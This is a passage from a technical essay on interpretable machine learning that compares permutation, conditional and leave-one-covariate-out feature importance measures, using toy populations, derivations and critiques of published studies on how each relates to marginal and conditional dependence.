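Squaring this and averaging gives two squares and a cross product. The cross product averages to zero, because $Y - m(X)$ has mean zero once $X$ and the new value are known. Subtracting the original loss, $\mathbb{E}[(Y - m(X))^2]$, leaves

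$$\mathrm{PFI}_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(m(X) - m(X')\right)^2\right].$$

The PFI of an optimal predictor is thus the average squared change in its prediction, so it cannot be negative. If $m$ is linear with coefficient $\beta_j$ for $X_j$, the score is $2\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j)$. The factor of 2 appears because the original and permuted values both vary. The formula does not include the correlation between $X_j$ and other features.

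In PROXY, $m(x) = x_1$, so $X_1$ scores 2 and $X_2$ scores 0. In SUPPRESSOR, $m(x) = x_1 - 0.6x_2$, so $X_1$ scores 2 and $X_2$ scores $2 \times 0.36 = 0.72$. In INTERACTION, $m(x) = x_1x_2$. Redrawing one sign flips the product half the time. Each flip changes the prediction by 2, so each feature scores $\frac{1}{2} \times 4 = 2$.

In these three populations, only $X_2$ in PROXY has a permutation importance of zero, and it is the only null feature. If the same scores were used to test for marginal dependence, they would be wrong about four of the six features. $X_2$ in PROXY scores zero although it is associated with the target, while $X_2$ in SUPPRESSOR and both features in INTERACTION have non-zero scores although none is associated with the target on its own.

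Squared loss still hides changes in spread. In the earlier example in which $Y$ is normal with mean $X_2$ and variance $\exp(X_1)$, the optimal prediction is $X_2$, and $X_1$ has a PFI of zero. Under a strictly proper loss, with a model that predicts the true distribution, the score becomes

$$\mathrm{PFI}_j = \mathbb{E}\left[d\big(P(Y \mid X),\, P(Y \mid X')\big)\right],$$

where $P(Y \mid X')$ is the model's forecast at the shuffled values. With cross-entropy, $X_1$ then scores $(e^1 - 1)/2 \approx 0.86$ nats. Cross-entropy can also give extreme scores. Ewald and colleagues consider an "exclusive or" without noise and a model that predicts it with complete certainty. After shuffling, the model gives probability zero to the correct answer half the time, so the PFI is infinite.

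### Marginal or conditional association?

Ewald and colleagues argue that a score can give insight into only one kind of association, and that PFI gives insight into marginal association under certain independence assumptions. They conclude that PFI is unsuitable for studying conditional association. The first premise is too strong, as the comparison of PROXY and SUPPRESSOR showed. The independence assumptions also need scrutiny.

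To interpret a non-zero score, Ewald and colleagues assume that $X_j$ is independent of the other features given the target. The theorem of König and colleagues then implies that the score can only come from marginal dependence between $X_j$ and the target. This result is useful because it holds for any model, however poor. The assumption would hold if the target were a disease and the features were symptoms it causes, with no other connection between the symptoms. But it fails in PROXY, SUPPRESSOR and INTERACTION, where the features remain dependent given the target.

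To interpret a score of zero, they also assume that $X_j$ is independent of the other features when the target is unknown, and that the model is optimal under cross-entropy. With a binary target, the two independence assumptions leave little room. Let $p = P(Y = 1)$. Let $g_1$ and $g_0$ be the densities of $X_j$ when $Y = 1$ and when $Y = 0$, and let $h_1$ and $h_0$ be those of $X_{-j}$. We can write the joint density of the features in two ways and subtract:

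$$\begin{aligned}
\text{independence given } Y: \quad & p\,g_1h_1 + (1-p)\,g_0h_0, \\
\text{independence without } Y: \quad & \left(p\,g_1 + (1-p)\,g_0\right)\left(p\,h_1 + (1-p)\,h_0\right), \\
\text{difference}: \quad & p(1-p)\,(g_1 - g_0)(h_1 - h_0) = 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The last line must hold for every combination of values, so either $g_1 = g_0$ throughout or $h_1 = h_0$ throughout. This means that either $X_j$ alone gives no information about the target, or all the other features together give none. To interpret a zero in this way, a doctor would need to know that either the biomarker or the entire remaining panel was useless for the diagnosis. The assumptions are less restrictive when the target has more categories. For example, a target with four categories can record the results of two independent coin tosses, and both assumptions then hold even though each toss is informative.

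Even then, we can't tell from the assumptions which relation PFI measures, because the two relations are equivalent under them. Suppose that $X_j$ is marginally independent of $Y$. Since it is also independent of $X_{-j}$ given $Y$, it is independent of $Y$ and $X_{-j}$ jointly, and is therefore null, as Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove. Conversely, a null feature that is independent of the other features is independent of those features and the target jointly, and so marginally independent of the target. Whenever Ewald and colleagues' reading of a zero applies, the feature is therefore also independent of the target given the other features.

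Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue the opposite, that PFI is zero for null features and only for them. They assume that the predictor is optimal, that the noise is additive (or its counterpart for binary targets), and that no feature is an exact function of the others. The two directions of their result depend on different assumptions.

Under the noise assumption, a score of zero implies that the feature is null. If the average squared change in prediction is zero, then $m(X) = m(X')$ with probability one. Given $X_{-j}$, the original and new values of $X_j$ are independent, so $m(X)$ and $m(X')$ are too. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant. The prediction therefore does not vary with $X_j$ given $X_{-j}$, and by the noise assumption the feature is null. The same argument works without that assumption if the model predicts the whole distribution under a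 strictly proper loss.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that a null feature scores zero because the optimal predictor does not use it, so shuffling it changes nothing. But TWO-BLOCK meets all their assumptions and has several optimal predictors, which differ on feature combinations that never occur and give different scores.

| Optimal rule in TWO-BLOCK | PFI of $X_1$ | PFI of $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
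| predict 1 if $x_1 > 1.5$, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| predict 1 if $x_2 > 1.5$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| predict 1 if both exceed 1.5, otherwise 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| average the two single-feature rules | 0.125 | 0.125 |

For instance, under the rule that uses only $x_1$, the new value of $X_1$ comes from the other block half the time and changes the prediction by 1, which gives a score of 0.5. But $X_1$ is null, so PFI is not sound for conditional dependence here. TWO-BLOCK can even support the reading by Ewald and colleagues. If the noise is small enough that the block can be determined from the target, the features are independent given the target, and the non-zero score correctly indicates that $X_1$ is marginally dependent on $Y$.

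The missing condition is that every combination of feature values that shuffling can produce is also possible in the population. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, explicitly assume such a condition, namely that the features have a density on the cube $[0,1]^p$ that never falls below some positive constant. Their results then imply that PFI is zero exactly when leaving the feature out would not raise the lowest possible squared loss. Khan, Saarela and Kustra (2025), in *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models*, use a similar condition, known in causal statistics as positivity.

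Reyero Lobo and colleagues are right that, under this condition and with an optimal predictor, PFI is sound and complete for conditional dependence, apart from changes in spread that squared loss can't detect. Without the condition, a zero score still means the feature is null, but a non-zero score doesn't prove conditional dependence.

### Predictions where data are scarce

PROXY satisfies the condition, since normally distributed features with correlation 0.6 can take any pair of values. But a training sample from PROXY will contain few cases with a high $x_1$ and a low $x_2$, and shuffling creates many of them, which forces the model to extrapolate. Hooker and Mentch attribute misleading scores to this extrapolation. In their example, a model includes both gender and pregnancy, and shuffling would create pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

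Khan and colleagues analyse the resulting bias by splitting up the score. A version for one fitted model $f$ shows where the bias arises. Let $b(x) = f(x) - m(x)$ be the model's error relative to the optimal prediction. Then

$$\mathrm{PFI}_j(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[(m(X) - m(X'))^2\right] + \left\{\mathbb{E}[b(X')^2] - \mathbb{E}[b(X)^2]\right\} + 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[b(X')\,(m(X') - m(X))\right].$$

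The first term is the optimal predictor's score. The difference in braces is the model's additional squared error on shuffled data. We can split these squared errors into bias and variance over repeated training samples. The remaining term is negative when the model underestimates how far the true mean moves after shuffling.

Suppose that $X_j$ is null and that $m$ is written without it. Then $m(X') = m(X)$, so the final term vanishes, as Reyero Lobo and colleagues point out, and only the difference in braces is left. They expect extrapolation to stop mattering as the model approaches the optimal predictor. But a model can approach the optimal predictor on ordinary data while still predicting poorly at rare combinations of feature values. If shuffling makes no combination more than $c$ times as likely as before, the squared error on shuffled data is at most $c$ times the error on ordinary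 data, so the two shrink together. The density condition used by Bénard and colleagues guarantees such a $c$. No such $c$ exists for correlated normal features, because shuffling makes some distant combinations arbitrarily many times more likely.

Hooker and Mentch demonstrate the additional error in an experiment. They set $Y = X_1 + \varepsilon$, made $X_1$ and $X_2$ uniform on $[0,1]$ and strongly dependent (through a Gaussian copula with correlation 0.9), and trained random forests on 200 cases. $X_2$ is null, so the predictions should not change with $x_2$, and near the data they hardly did. The problem arises in the empty corner with a high $x_1$ and a low $x_2$. In some trees, the cell that covers this corner contains training cases with a high $x_1$, and in others it contains cases with a low $x_1$. The forest averages these trees, so its prediction in the corner falls in between.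 Shuffling $X_2$ therefore changes the predictions and gives a null feature some importance. Neural networks had a different problem, in that their predictions away from the data varied greatly from one training run to the next.

Relevant features can also receive too much importance. In another experiment, Hooker and Mentch used ten features and a linear target. $X_1$ to $X_5$ all had a coefficient of 1, and only $X_1$ and $X_2$ depended on each other. For the optimal predictor, these five features have equal PFI. With 2,000 observations, forests and neural networks ranked $X_1$ and $X_2$ above the other three, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. Linear regressions kept the correct order because they extrapolate correctly when the target is linear. In a variant with up to 5,000 observations, more data removed the distortion when the dependence was weak, but only reduced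 it when the dependence was strong.

In similar simulations, Khan and colleagues built a target from interactions, logarithms, a cubic and a sine wave. All features were independent in one design. In the other two, $X_1$ had a correlation of 0.9 with another feature or of 0.93 with a combination of several. The true PFI of $X_1$ is 8 in all three designs, so any systematic difference between the estimates is bias. They report that high correlation biases the estimates because the models extrapolate poorly. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) also treats extrapolation as a flaw of the method and proposes alternatives, including one that redraws a feature from its distribution given the others.

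### What forest importance converges to

Random forest software has long reported a "mean decrease in accuracy", or MDA, which is Breiman's permutation importance. For two decades, nobody had proved what MDA converges to for the original algorithm. Bénard and colleagues found that popular packages calculated it in different ways. The Python library scikit-learn shuffles a feature's values in a test set and measures the error of the whole forest. The R package ranger follows Breiman, measuring each tree's error on its own out-of-bag rows and averaging the increases. The R package randomForestSRC also offers a version that measures the whole forest's error on out-of-bag rows. The older randomForest package can divide the result by its standard deviation. Bénard and colleagues consider this questionable because an irrelevant feature can have a standard deviation near zero, which can make the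 ratio high.

They prove that the scikit-learn and Breiman versions both converge to $\mathbb{E}[(m(X) - m(X'))^2]$, the PFI of the optimal predictor. The proof requires the density condition, a continuous $m$ and trees that become accurate as the data grow. The forest-level out-of-bag version has a different limit because it shuffles separately for each tree, so the forest's prediction averages over many shuffled values before the error is squared. In PROXY, its limit for $X_1$ is 1 instead of 2. The limit is zero for the same features as ordinary PFI, but it can rank the other features differently.

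Bénard and colleagues also split the limit of ordinary PFI into parts that are never negative:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(m(X) \mid X_{-j})\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(m(X') \mid X_{-j})\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\mathbb{E}[m(X) \mid X_{-j}] - \mathbb{E}[m(X') \mid X_{-j}]\right)^2\right].$$

These are, in the order of the formula, the rise in the lowest possible loss when the feature is unavailable, the variance of the prediction when random values replace the feature, and the squared shift in the average prediction that the replacement causes. They add up as follows in the populations with a unique optimal predictor.

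| Population and feature | Rise in loss without the feature | Variance with random values | Squared shift in average | PFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROXY, $X_1$ | 0.64 | 1 | 0.36 | 2 |
| PROXY, $X_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SUPPRESSOR, $X_1$ | 0.64 | 1 | 0.36 | 2 |
| SUPPRESSOR, $X_2$ | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| INTERACTION, each feature | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The rise in loss is the predictive accuracy that only this feature can supply. Bénard and colleagues see no clear interpretation for the shift in the average, which disappears when the features are independent. Because PFI is the sum of all three parts, its size doesn't show how much accuracy a researcher would lose without the feature. $X_1$ has the same PFI in PROXY and INTERACTION, but dropping it loses less accuracy in PROXY, where $X_2$ can partly replace it.

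The ranking can even be reversed. In an example from Bénard and colleagues, the target equals $1.5X_1X_2$ plus noise when $X_3$ is positive, and $X_4X_5$ plus noise when $X_3$ is negative. The correlation is 0.9 between $X_1$ and $X_2$, and 0.6 between $X_4$ and $X_5$. After division by twice the variance of the target, the limit of PFI is 0.64 for $X_1$ and 0.21 for $X_4$. But the share of the target's variance explained falls by only 7 percentage points without $X_1$, and by 10 without $X_4$. In a forest trained on 3,000 observations, the score for $X_1$ was only 0.24. The product $X_1X_2$ changes most at combinations missing from the training data, where the forest could not predict the change accurately. Extrapolation makes the estimate far too low in this example, whereas Hooker and Mentch found inflated scores.

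Forests also offer impurity importance, which needs no shuffling. Impurity is the variance of the target among the training cases in one cell of a tree. The method credits each split's reduction in impurity to the feature used for the split, then averages over the trees. Bénard and colleagues cite a proof by Scornet that this score converges to a well-defined quantity when the features are independent and their effects add up. Otherwise it has no single target, because the credit depends on how the trees grow. In INTERACTION, splitting on one feature lowers impurity only after the tree has split on the other, so the feature used second receives all the credit. In TWO-BLOCK, a split on either feature separates the blocks completely, so the feature used first receives all the credit. Hooker and Mentch note that impurity importance also tends to favour features with many possible split points.

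### Noise features in a simulation

Ewald and colleagues support their reading of PFI with a simulation of five features. $X_1$, $X_3$ and $X_5$ are independent and standard normal. $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, and $X_4$ is $X_3$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The target is

$$Y = X_4 + X_5 + X_4X_5 + \varepsilon_Y,$$

where $\varepsilon_Y$ also has a standard deviation of 0.1. They trained a linear regression with all pairwise interactions and a random forest on 7,000 cases, and both models explained more than 99% of the variance in the test data. $X_1$ and $X_2$ have no connection with the target, yet both received a non-zero PFI from the linear regression.

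The fitted regression contained the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$. Because the two features are almost equal on real data, this term is almost zero there, and the model's predictions are nearly optimal. Shuffling $X_1$ makes the features differ, and the term alone then adds about $2 \times 0.36^2 \approx 0.26$ to a squared error that was 0.0103. The model's score for $X_1$ consists entirely of error added by shuffling.

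Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that this is a failure of estimation, since the optimal predictor gives both features a PFI of zero. They add that the design breaks their rule against features that are exact functions of others, but it does not, because the added noise keeps $X_2$ from being an exact function of $X_1$. They are right about the estimation, but the error is hard to remove by collecting more data. With 7,000 cases, the standard error of the coefficient of $X_2$ is about $0.1 / (0.001\sqrt{7000}) \approx 1.2$, so a value of 0.36 is smaller than chance would usually produce. Over repeated samples, errors of this size would give $X_1$ and $X_2$ an average PFI of about 2.9, not far below the value of about 4 for $X_4$ and $X_5$. Reducing that average to 1% of the PFI of $X_5$ would take about 500,000 cases.

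The rest of the simulation fits the conditional reading better than Ewald and colleagues suggest. By their equations, $X_4$ and $X_5$ are both associated with the target given all the other features, although they write that only $X_5$ is. The target depends on $X_4$ itself, and $X_3$ is only a noisy copy of $X_4$. Under squared loss, leaving out $X_4$ triples the lowest possible error, from 0.01 to 0.03. The LOCO importance of $X_4$ is still only about 1% of that of $X_5$, because leaving out $X_5$ raises the error by 2.01.

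$X_3$ is associated with the target only through $X_4$, so it is null. PFI gave it no importance, which Ewald and colleagues count as a miss because they were looking for marginal association. Applied to the random forest, PFI selected $X_4$ and $X_5$, the only two features that are not null.

### Do fitted models ignore null features?

The two groups also disagree about the bicycle data. Ewald and colleagues warn that the features with the highest PFI may owe their scores to associations with other features, and may not be associated with rentals at all. Reyero Lobo and colleagues respond that the feature "year", which distinguishes 2011 from 2012 and which they consider unimportant, had a PFI close to zero in all four of their models. These were gradient boosting (which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors), a random forest, a neural network and support vector regression.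 They conclude that training filters out features that add nothing.

That conclusion is too general. In the version of the data that Ewald and colleagues use, "year" is null because the number of days since the start of 2011 determines it. Yet it ranked third by PFI in their forest. Shuffling "year" creates impossible combinations, such as the tenth day of the records with the year 2012, so its score can differ greatly between equally accurate models. One forest may learn the growth in rentals from the count of days, while another learns part of it from the year. The near-zero scores therefore show only that the models of Reyero Lobo and colleagues made little use of "year".

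Reyero Lobo and colleagues acknowledge that the status of "year" is debatable, so they also added an artificial feature to the bicycle data. It had a correlation of 0.9 with a combination of the original features but contained no further information about rentals. Its PFI was also zero, which is better evidence because this feature is null by construction.

They then tested the idea more widely on simulated data. The models included linear regression, several kinds of tree ensemble, neural networks, nearest-neighbour prediction, a combination of all the basic methods, and TabICL, a recent neural network for tables. The eight designs ranged from two features to 100 and included interactions and binary targets. Features were correlated in seven of them, at a strength of 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. Null features generally received negligible PFI. Neural networks and nearest-neighbour prediction sometimes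 gave them small positive scores when correlation was strong, but these stayed well below the scores of relevant features. They know of no fully valid significance test for PFI, so a researcher with real data has no firm threshold for treating a small score as zero.

These results make it plausible that a good model largely ignores null features when correlations are moderate or fairly strong. They provide much less evidence about near-duplicates, such as $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the five-feature simulation, whose correlation is about 0.9999995. Two sensors that record the same quantity can have a correlation much closer to that figure than to 0.9.

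## Conditional importance and leaving a feature out

Much of the trouble with permutation importance comes from combinations of feature values that never occur. Conditional feature importance (CFI) avoids them by replacing a feature's value only with values that could occur alongside the other features, while leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO) does so by training a new model without the feature.

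*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) introduced the conditional version for forests. It illustrates the need for this version with a study by Silber and Rosenbaum, in which hospitals with more complications after surgery also had higher mortality. Hospitals that treat many severely ill patients have more of both, and the association disappears after adjusting for severity. The complication rate corresponds to $X_2$ in PROXY. Shuffling complication rates among all hospitals would break their links with both severity and mortality. Strobl and colleagues therefore shuffle a feature only among cases that are similar in the other features.

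### Redrawing a feature given the others

CFI applies the same idea to any model. For each case, we draw a new value $\tilde X_j$ from the distribution of $X_j$ given the other features, without looking at the target or the original value. If $\tilde X$ is the feature vector with this new value in place, then

$$\mathrm{CFI}_j = \mathbb{E}\left[L(Y, f(\tilde X))\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L(Y, f(X))\right].$$

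CFI is sound for conditional dependence whatever the model. König and colleagues prove this as a special case of a more general result.

1. The joint distribution of the real data is $P(Y, X_j, X_{-j}) = P(X_j \mid Y, X_{-j})\,P(Y, X_{-j})$.
2. If $X_j$ is null, the target says nothing more about it once the other features are known, so $P(X_j \mid Y, X_{-j}) = P(X_j \mid X_{-j})$.
3. The redrawn data have the joint distribution $P(X_j \mid X_{-j})\,P(Y, X_{-j})$ by construction.
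4. For a null feature, the two joint distributions are therefore equal, and no function of the features can have a different expected loss under them.

The proof assumes nothing about the model except a finite expected loss, so every null feature has a CFI of zero even if the model is an overfitted network or has the wrong sign. In the earlier example, $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$, the target is unrelated to both, and the model is $x_1 - x_2$. The PFI of $X_1$ was 2, but its CFI is zero because redrawing $X_1$ given $X_2$ always returns the same value. In TWO-BLOCK, a redrawn value always stays in the same block, so both features have a CFI of zero under all four optimal rules, although their PFI ranged up to 0.5.

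### When a zero means that the feature is null

A model that always predicts the same number gives every feature a CFI of zero, so CFI is not complete for an arbitrary model. Under squared loss, we can describe exactly when a zero occurs. Since $X$ and $\tilde X$ have the same distribution, the terms $f(X)^2$ and $f(\tilde X)^2$ cancel on average when we expand the two squared errors. What remains is $2\,\mathbb{E}[Yf(X)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[Yf(\tilde X)]$. Given the other features, $f(\tilde X)$ is independent of $Y$ and has the same mean as $f(X)$, which gives

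$$\mathrm{CFI}_j = 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Cov}\big(m(X), f(X) \mid X_{-j}\big)\right],$$

where $m(X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$ as before. The score is zero if the model ignores the feature, but also if the model uses it in a way unrelated to its true effect. Suppose that $X_1$ is standard normal and independent of the other features, that $Y = X_1^2 + e$, and that the model predicts $x_1$. The covariance of $X_1^2$ and $X_1$ is zero, so $X_1$ has a CFI of zero even though the target depends on it and the model uses nothing else.

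An optimal model removes this problem. With $f = m$, the covariance becomes a variance, and the score is zero exactly when conditional mean independence holds. To also detect changes in spread, the score requires a model that predicts the target's true distribution and a strictly proper loss. The score is then the average of $d\big(P(Y \mid X), P(Y \mid \tilde X)\big)$, and by the same argument as for PFI, it is zero only if the feature is null. Ewald and colleagues state the result for cross-entropy. In the earlier example with variance $\exp(X_1)$, the two features are independent, so the CFI of $X_1$ equals its PFI under either loss.

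### Refitting without the feature

Lei and colleagues introduced LOCO in 2018. If $f_{-j}$ is a model trained on all the features except $X_j$, then

$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}\left[L(Y, f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L(Y, f(X))\right].$$

*A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson et al., 2020) defines the corresponding population quantity without reference to any algorithm. It compares the best predictions that any function in a rich class can make with and without the feature. The difference is $R^*_{-j} - R^*$, so the earlier results on risk irrelevance apply. Under a strictly proper loss, this difference is zero exactly when the feature is null.

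To apply these results to two trained models, both must be optimal. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show what happens otherwise under squared loss:

$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = (R^*_{-j} - R^*) + \mathbb{E}\left[(f_{-j}(X_{-j}) - m_{-j}(X_{-j}))^2\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[(f(X) - m(X))^2\right],$$

where $m_{-j}(X_{-j}) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_{-j}]$. A null feature gets a positive score if the reduced model is further from its optimum than the full model is from its own. This is how the day of the week obtained a non-zero LOCO in the bicycle data. The score is negative if the full model has the larger error. Linear regression tends to err in this direction, because the full model fits one extra coefficient to noise. With $n$ training cases, $p$ normally distributed features and noise variance $\sigma^2$, a null feature in a correctly specified linear regression has an average LOCO of

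$$-\sigma^2\,\frac{n-1}{(n-p)(n-p-1)},$$

or roughly $-\sigma^2/n$ in large samples. For 50 cases, 20 features and a noise variance of 1, it is about $-0.06$. CFI has no such error, provided that the redrawn values come from the right distribution.

### Why CFI is twice LOCO

Under squared loss with optimal models, the two measures differ only by a factor of two. The best prediction without $X_j$ is the average of $m(X)$ over the values that $X_j$ could take given the other features. LOCO is therefore the variance of $m(X)$ around that average, and CFI is twice the same variance:

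$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(m(X) \mid X_{-j})\right], \qquad \mathrm{CFI}_j = 2\,\mathrm{LOCO}_j.$$

The factor arises because the refitted model predicts the average over the missing feature's possible values, whereas CFI evaluates the original model at one random value. The random value adds variance equal to the variance that the feature explained. If we average the predictions over $K$ redraws before computing the loss, this added variance shrinks, and the score becomes $(1 + 1/K)\,\mathrm{LOCO}_j$. With 100 redraws, it exceeds LOCO by 1%. Reyero Lobo and colleagues use this relation to estimate LOCO without refitting the model. They also correct a theorem in the later version of the paper by Hooker and Mentch, under which the two measures would be equal.

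Researchers in sensitivity analysis, who study how the inputs of a simulation affect its output, call this quantity the total Sobol index. In *A Principled Approach*, Reyero Lobo and colleagues list several formulas for it as equivalent, but the first, $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{-j})]$, is wrong because it includes the noise. For $X_2$ in PROXY, it would give the variance of $e$ instead of zero. The correct formula replaces the target $Y$ with the optimal prediction, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$.

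They use the equivalence to dispute a common view, which they quote from a textbook by Molnar, that CFI and LOCO are not comparable because CFI interprets a single model and LOCO a learning algorithm. The equivalence shows they are right for optimal models and squared loss, but Molnar's distinction still matters for the models people actually train, since a poor refit changes LOCO but not CFI.

The factor of two is also specific to squared loss. Under cross-entropy, LOCO with optimal models is the conditional mutual information, and CFI can be much larger. In an "exclusive or" without noise, removing one input leaves the output equally likely to be 0 or 1, so that input's LOCO is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, while its CFI, like its PFI, is infinite.

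The four populations have the following scores under squared loss.

| Population and feature | Null? | LOCO | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROXY, $X_1$ | no | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| PROXY, $X_2$ | yes | 0 | 0 |
| SUPPRESSOR, $X_1$ | no | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| SUPPRESSOR, $X_2$ | no | 0.2304 | 0.4608 |
| INTERACTION, each feature | no | 1 | 2 |
| TWO-BLOCK, each feature | yes | 0 | 0 |

Both measures separate the null features from the rest in every population, including TWO-BLOCK, where PFI could not. They are unsuitable as tests for marginal dependence because they give zero to both features in TWO-BLOCK, which are associated with the target, and high scores to both features in INTERACTION, which are not individually associated with it.

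### Redundant features and groups

A feature's LOCO reflects only what no other feature can supply, so correlation lowers it. In a linear model with normally distributed features, the optimal LOCO is $\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j \mid X_{-j})$, where $\beta_j$ is the coefficient. With two standardised features of correlation $\rho$, this becomes

$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = \beta_j^2(1 - \rho^2).$$

In a linear model with two features, a feature with coefficient 1 has a LOCO of 1 if the two are uncorrelated, and about 0.02 if their correlation is 0.99. If the features are exact duplicates, both have a LOCO of zero, however strongly they predict the target.

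This can reorder a ranking considerably. In the simulation by Strobl and colleagues, the target is linear in twelve standardised features, and the first four have pairwise correlations of 0.9. $X_1$ has a coefficient of 5, and $X_7$, which is independent of all the other features, has a coefficient of $-2$. Given its three correlates, $X_1$ retains only 13% of its variance, so its optimal LOCO is $25 \times 0.132 \approx 3.3$, which is lower than the value of 4 for $X_7$. PFI reverses this order, with scores of 50 for $X_1$ and 8 for $X_7$.

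Redundancy probably also explains part of the data scientist's puzzle about bicycle rentals. The number of days since the start of 2011 ranked first under PFI but only sixth under LOCO. A forest refitted without this feature can recover most of its information from the year, season and month.

Verdinelli and Wasserman regard the reduction as a distortion and propose dividing LOCO by the average variance of $X_j$ given the other features. In a linear model, this restores $\beta_j^2$. The ratio is undefined for exact duplicates, where both quantities are zero, and for near-duplicates it divides one very small estimate by another. Whether redundancy should lower a score depends on what the researcher wants to know.

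A more direct remedy is to remove several features together. Williamson and colleagues define importance this way for any group $S$. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) restates their definition as a comparison between the best function of all the features and the best function whose output never changes with the features in $S$. Under a strictly proper loss, a group scores zero exactly when the target is independent of the whole group given the remaining features. CFI also extends to groups if we redraw all the features in the group jointly.

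A group's score can be larger or smaller than the sum of its features' individual scores. In TWO-BLOCK, each feature scores zero on its own, but removing both raises the lowest squared loss by 0.25, the variance of the block's mean. Two features with coefficients of 1 and a correlation of 0.99 have individual scores of about 0.02 and a joint score of 3.98. In INTERACTION, however, each feature scores 1 and so does the pair, because neither feature improves prediction without the other.

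Reyero Lobo and colleagues suggest removing repeated features beforehand, or keeping one representative of each group. This works for exact copies, but in TWO-BLOCK a researcher would find the problem only by testing the pair. With the bicycle data, she could remove all the calendar features together, then all the weather features, before asking which member of each group matters.

### Importance relative to a chosen subset

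The doctor who wants to know whether two blood values could replace a third is asking about conditional independence given a chosen subset $X_G$. König and colleagues proposed relative feature importance for such questions. It redraws $X_j$ from its distribution given $X_G$, without using the target or the remaining features $X_R$. The measure equals PFI when $G$ is empty and CFI when $G$ contains all the other features.

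Between these extremes, the redraw breaks $X_j$'s link with $X_R$ as well as its link with the target. König and colleagues prove that a non-zero score implies that $X_j$ depends on $Y$ given $X_G$, or on $X_R$ given $X_G$ and $Y$, or both. To conclude that the biomarker depends on the disease given the chosen pair, the doctor must rule out the second dependence. Ewald and colleagues show that a zero score implies that $X_j$ is independent of $Y$ given $X_G$ if the model is optimal under cross-entropy and $X_j$ is also independent of $X_R$ given $X_G$ alone. As with PFI, when all these assumptions hold, the biomarker is independent of the disease given the chosen pair exactly when it is null given the whole panel, so the distinction that the doctor cares about disappears.

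The doctor can answer her question with fewer assumptions by refitting. She can train one model on the two chosen biomarkers and another on those two plus the third, then compare their losses. If both models are optimal under cross-entropy, the difference is zero exactly when the third biomarker is independent of the disease given the other two. The other biomarkers in the panel don't affect the result. If the chosen subset is empty, this comparison is called leave one covariate in (LOCI).

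Relative importance has a different advantage, which is that $G$ may include variables the model was not trained on. König and colleagues simulated a hidden variable $C$ that affects two features, $X_2$ and $X_3$, and the target. $X_3$ has no other connection with the target, but a model trained without $C$ uses $X_3$ as a substitute for $C$, with a coefficient of 0.67. From their equations, the optimal model gives $X_3$ a PFI of 1.11 and a CFI of 0.67. Both are non-zero because $X_3$ improves predictions when $C$ is unavailable. When they redrew $X_3$ given $C$, its importance vanished. A later audit can therefore show that the model uses a feature as a substitute for a variable missing from the training data.

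### Drawing from the conditional distribution

All the guarantees for CFI assume that we can draw from the true distribution of $X_j$ given the other features. Researchers must estimate this distribution, often with a second regression.

1. Train a model to predict $X_j$ from the other features.
2. Subtract its prediction from the actual value of $X_j$ in every row. The differences are the residuals.
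3. Shuffle the residuals among the rows.
4. Add each row's new residual to its predicted value of $X_j$.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the redrawn values approach the right distribution if the regression approaches the true conditional mean and the residuals are independent of the other features. The second condition holds for normally distributed features and in all four small populations.

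In TWO-BLOCK, however, the regression must be flexible enough to predict 0.5 for $X_1$ throughout the lower block and 2.5 throughout the upper. A straight line cannot do this, and some of the values redrawn with it for the lower block exceed 1.5. $X_1$ then gets a positive score under the optimal rule that predicts 1 when $x_1 > 1.5$, even though it is a null feature.

The condition on the residuals fails for many categorical features. Suppose a tenth of the women in a dataset are pregnant and none of the men are. The regression predicts 0.1 for women and 0 for men, so the residuals are 0.9 or $-0.1$ for women and 0 for men. Shuffling the residuals gives some men a pregnancy value of 0.9, close to the impossible case of a pregnant man that CFI should avoid.

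Strobl and colleagues use the forest itself instead of a separate regression. They divide the feature space into cells at the trees' split points and shuffle $X_j$ within each cell, which only approximates conditioning on the exact values of the other features. *Conditional permutation importance revisited* (Debeer and Strobl, 2020) treats a threshold in the algorithm as a setting that moves the score towards a conditional or a marginal measure. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases*, a letter about forest terminology, acknowledges that the name "conditional variable importance" is potentially misleading. A forest's "conditional" score may therefore lie between PFI and CFI.

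Other researchers generate knockoffs, synthetic copies of the features that preserve the relations among them. König and colleagues used knockoffs in their simulations, and Borgonovo and colleagues combine them with a transformation to normal distributions. A knockoff may remain correlated with the original value even given the other features, which makes the scores of relevant features too low but leaves those of null features at zero. Normalizing flows, neural networks that learn a whole distribution, can represent complicated dependence, but Reyero Lobo and colleagues consider them impractical because they need so much training data.

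The harm from an inaccurate sampler depends on the model. In the five-feature simulation by Ewald and colleagues, shuffling $X_1$ added about 0.26 to the squared error because the regression contained $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$. Redrawing $X_1$ from its exact conditional distribution adds nothing. A sampler that misses the right value by about 0.1 would add $0.36^2 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0013$, an eighth of the model's original error.

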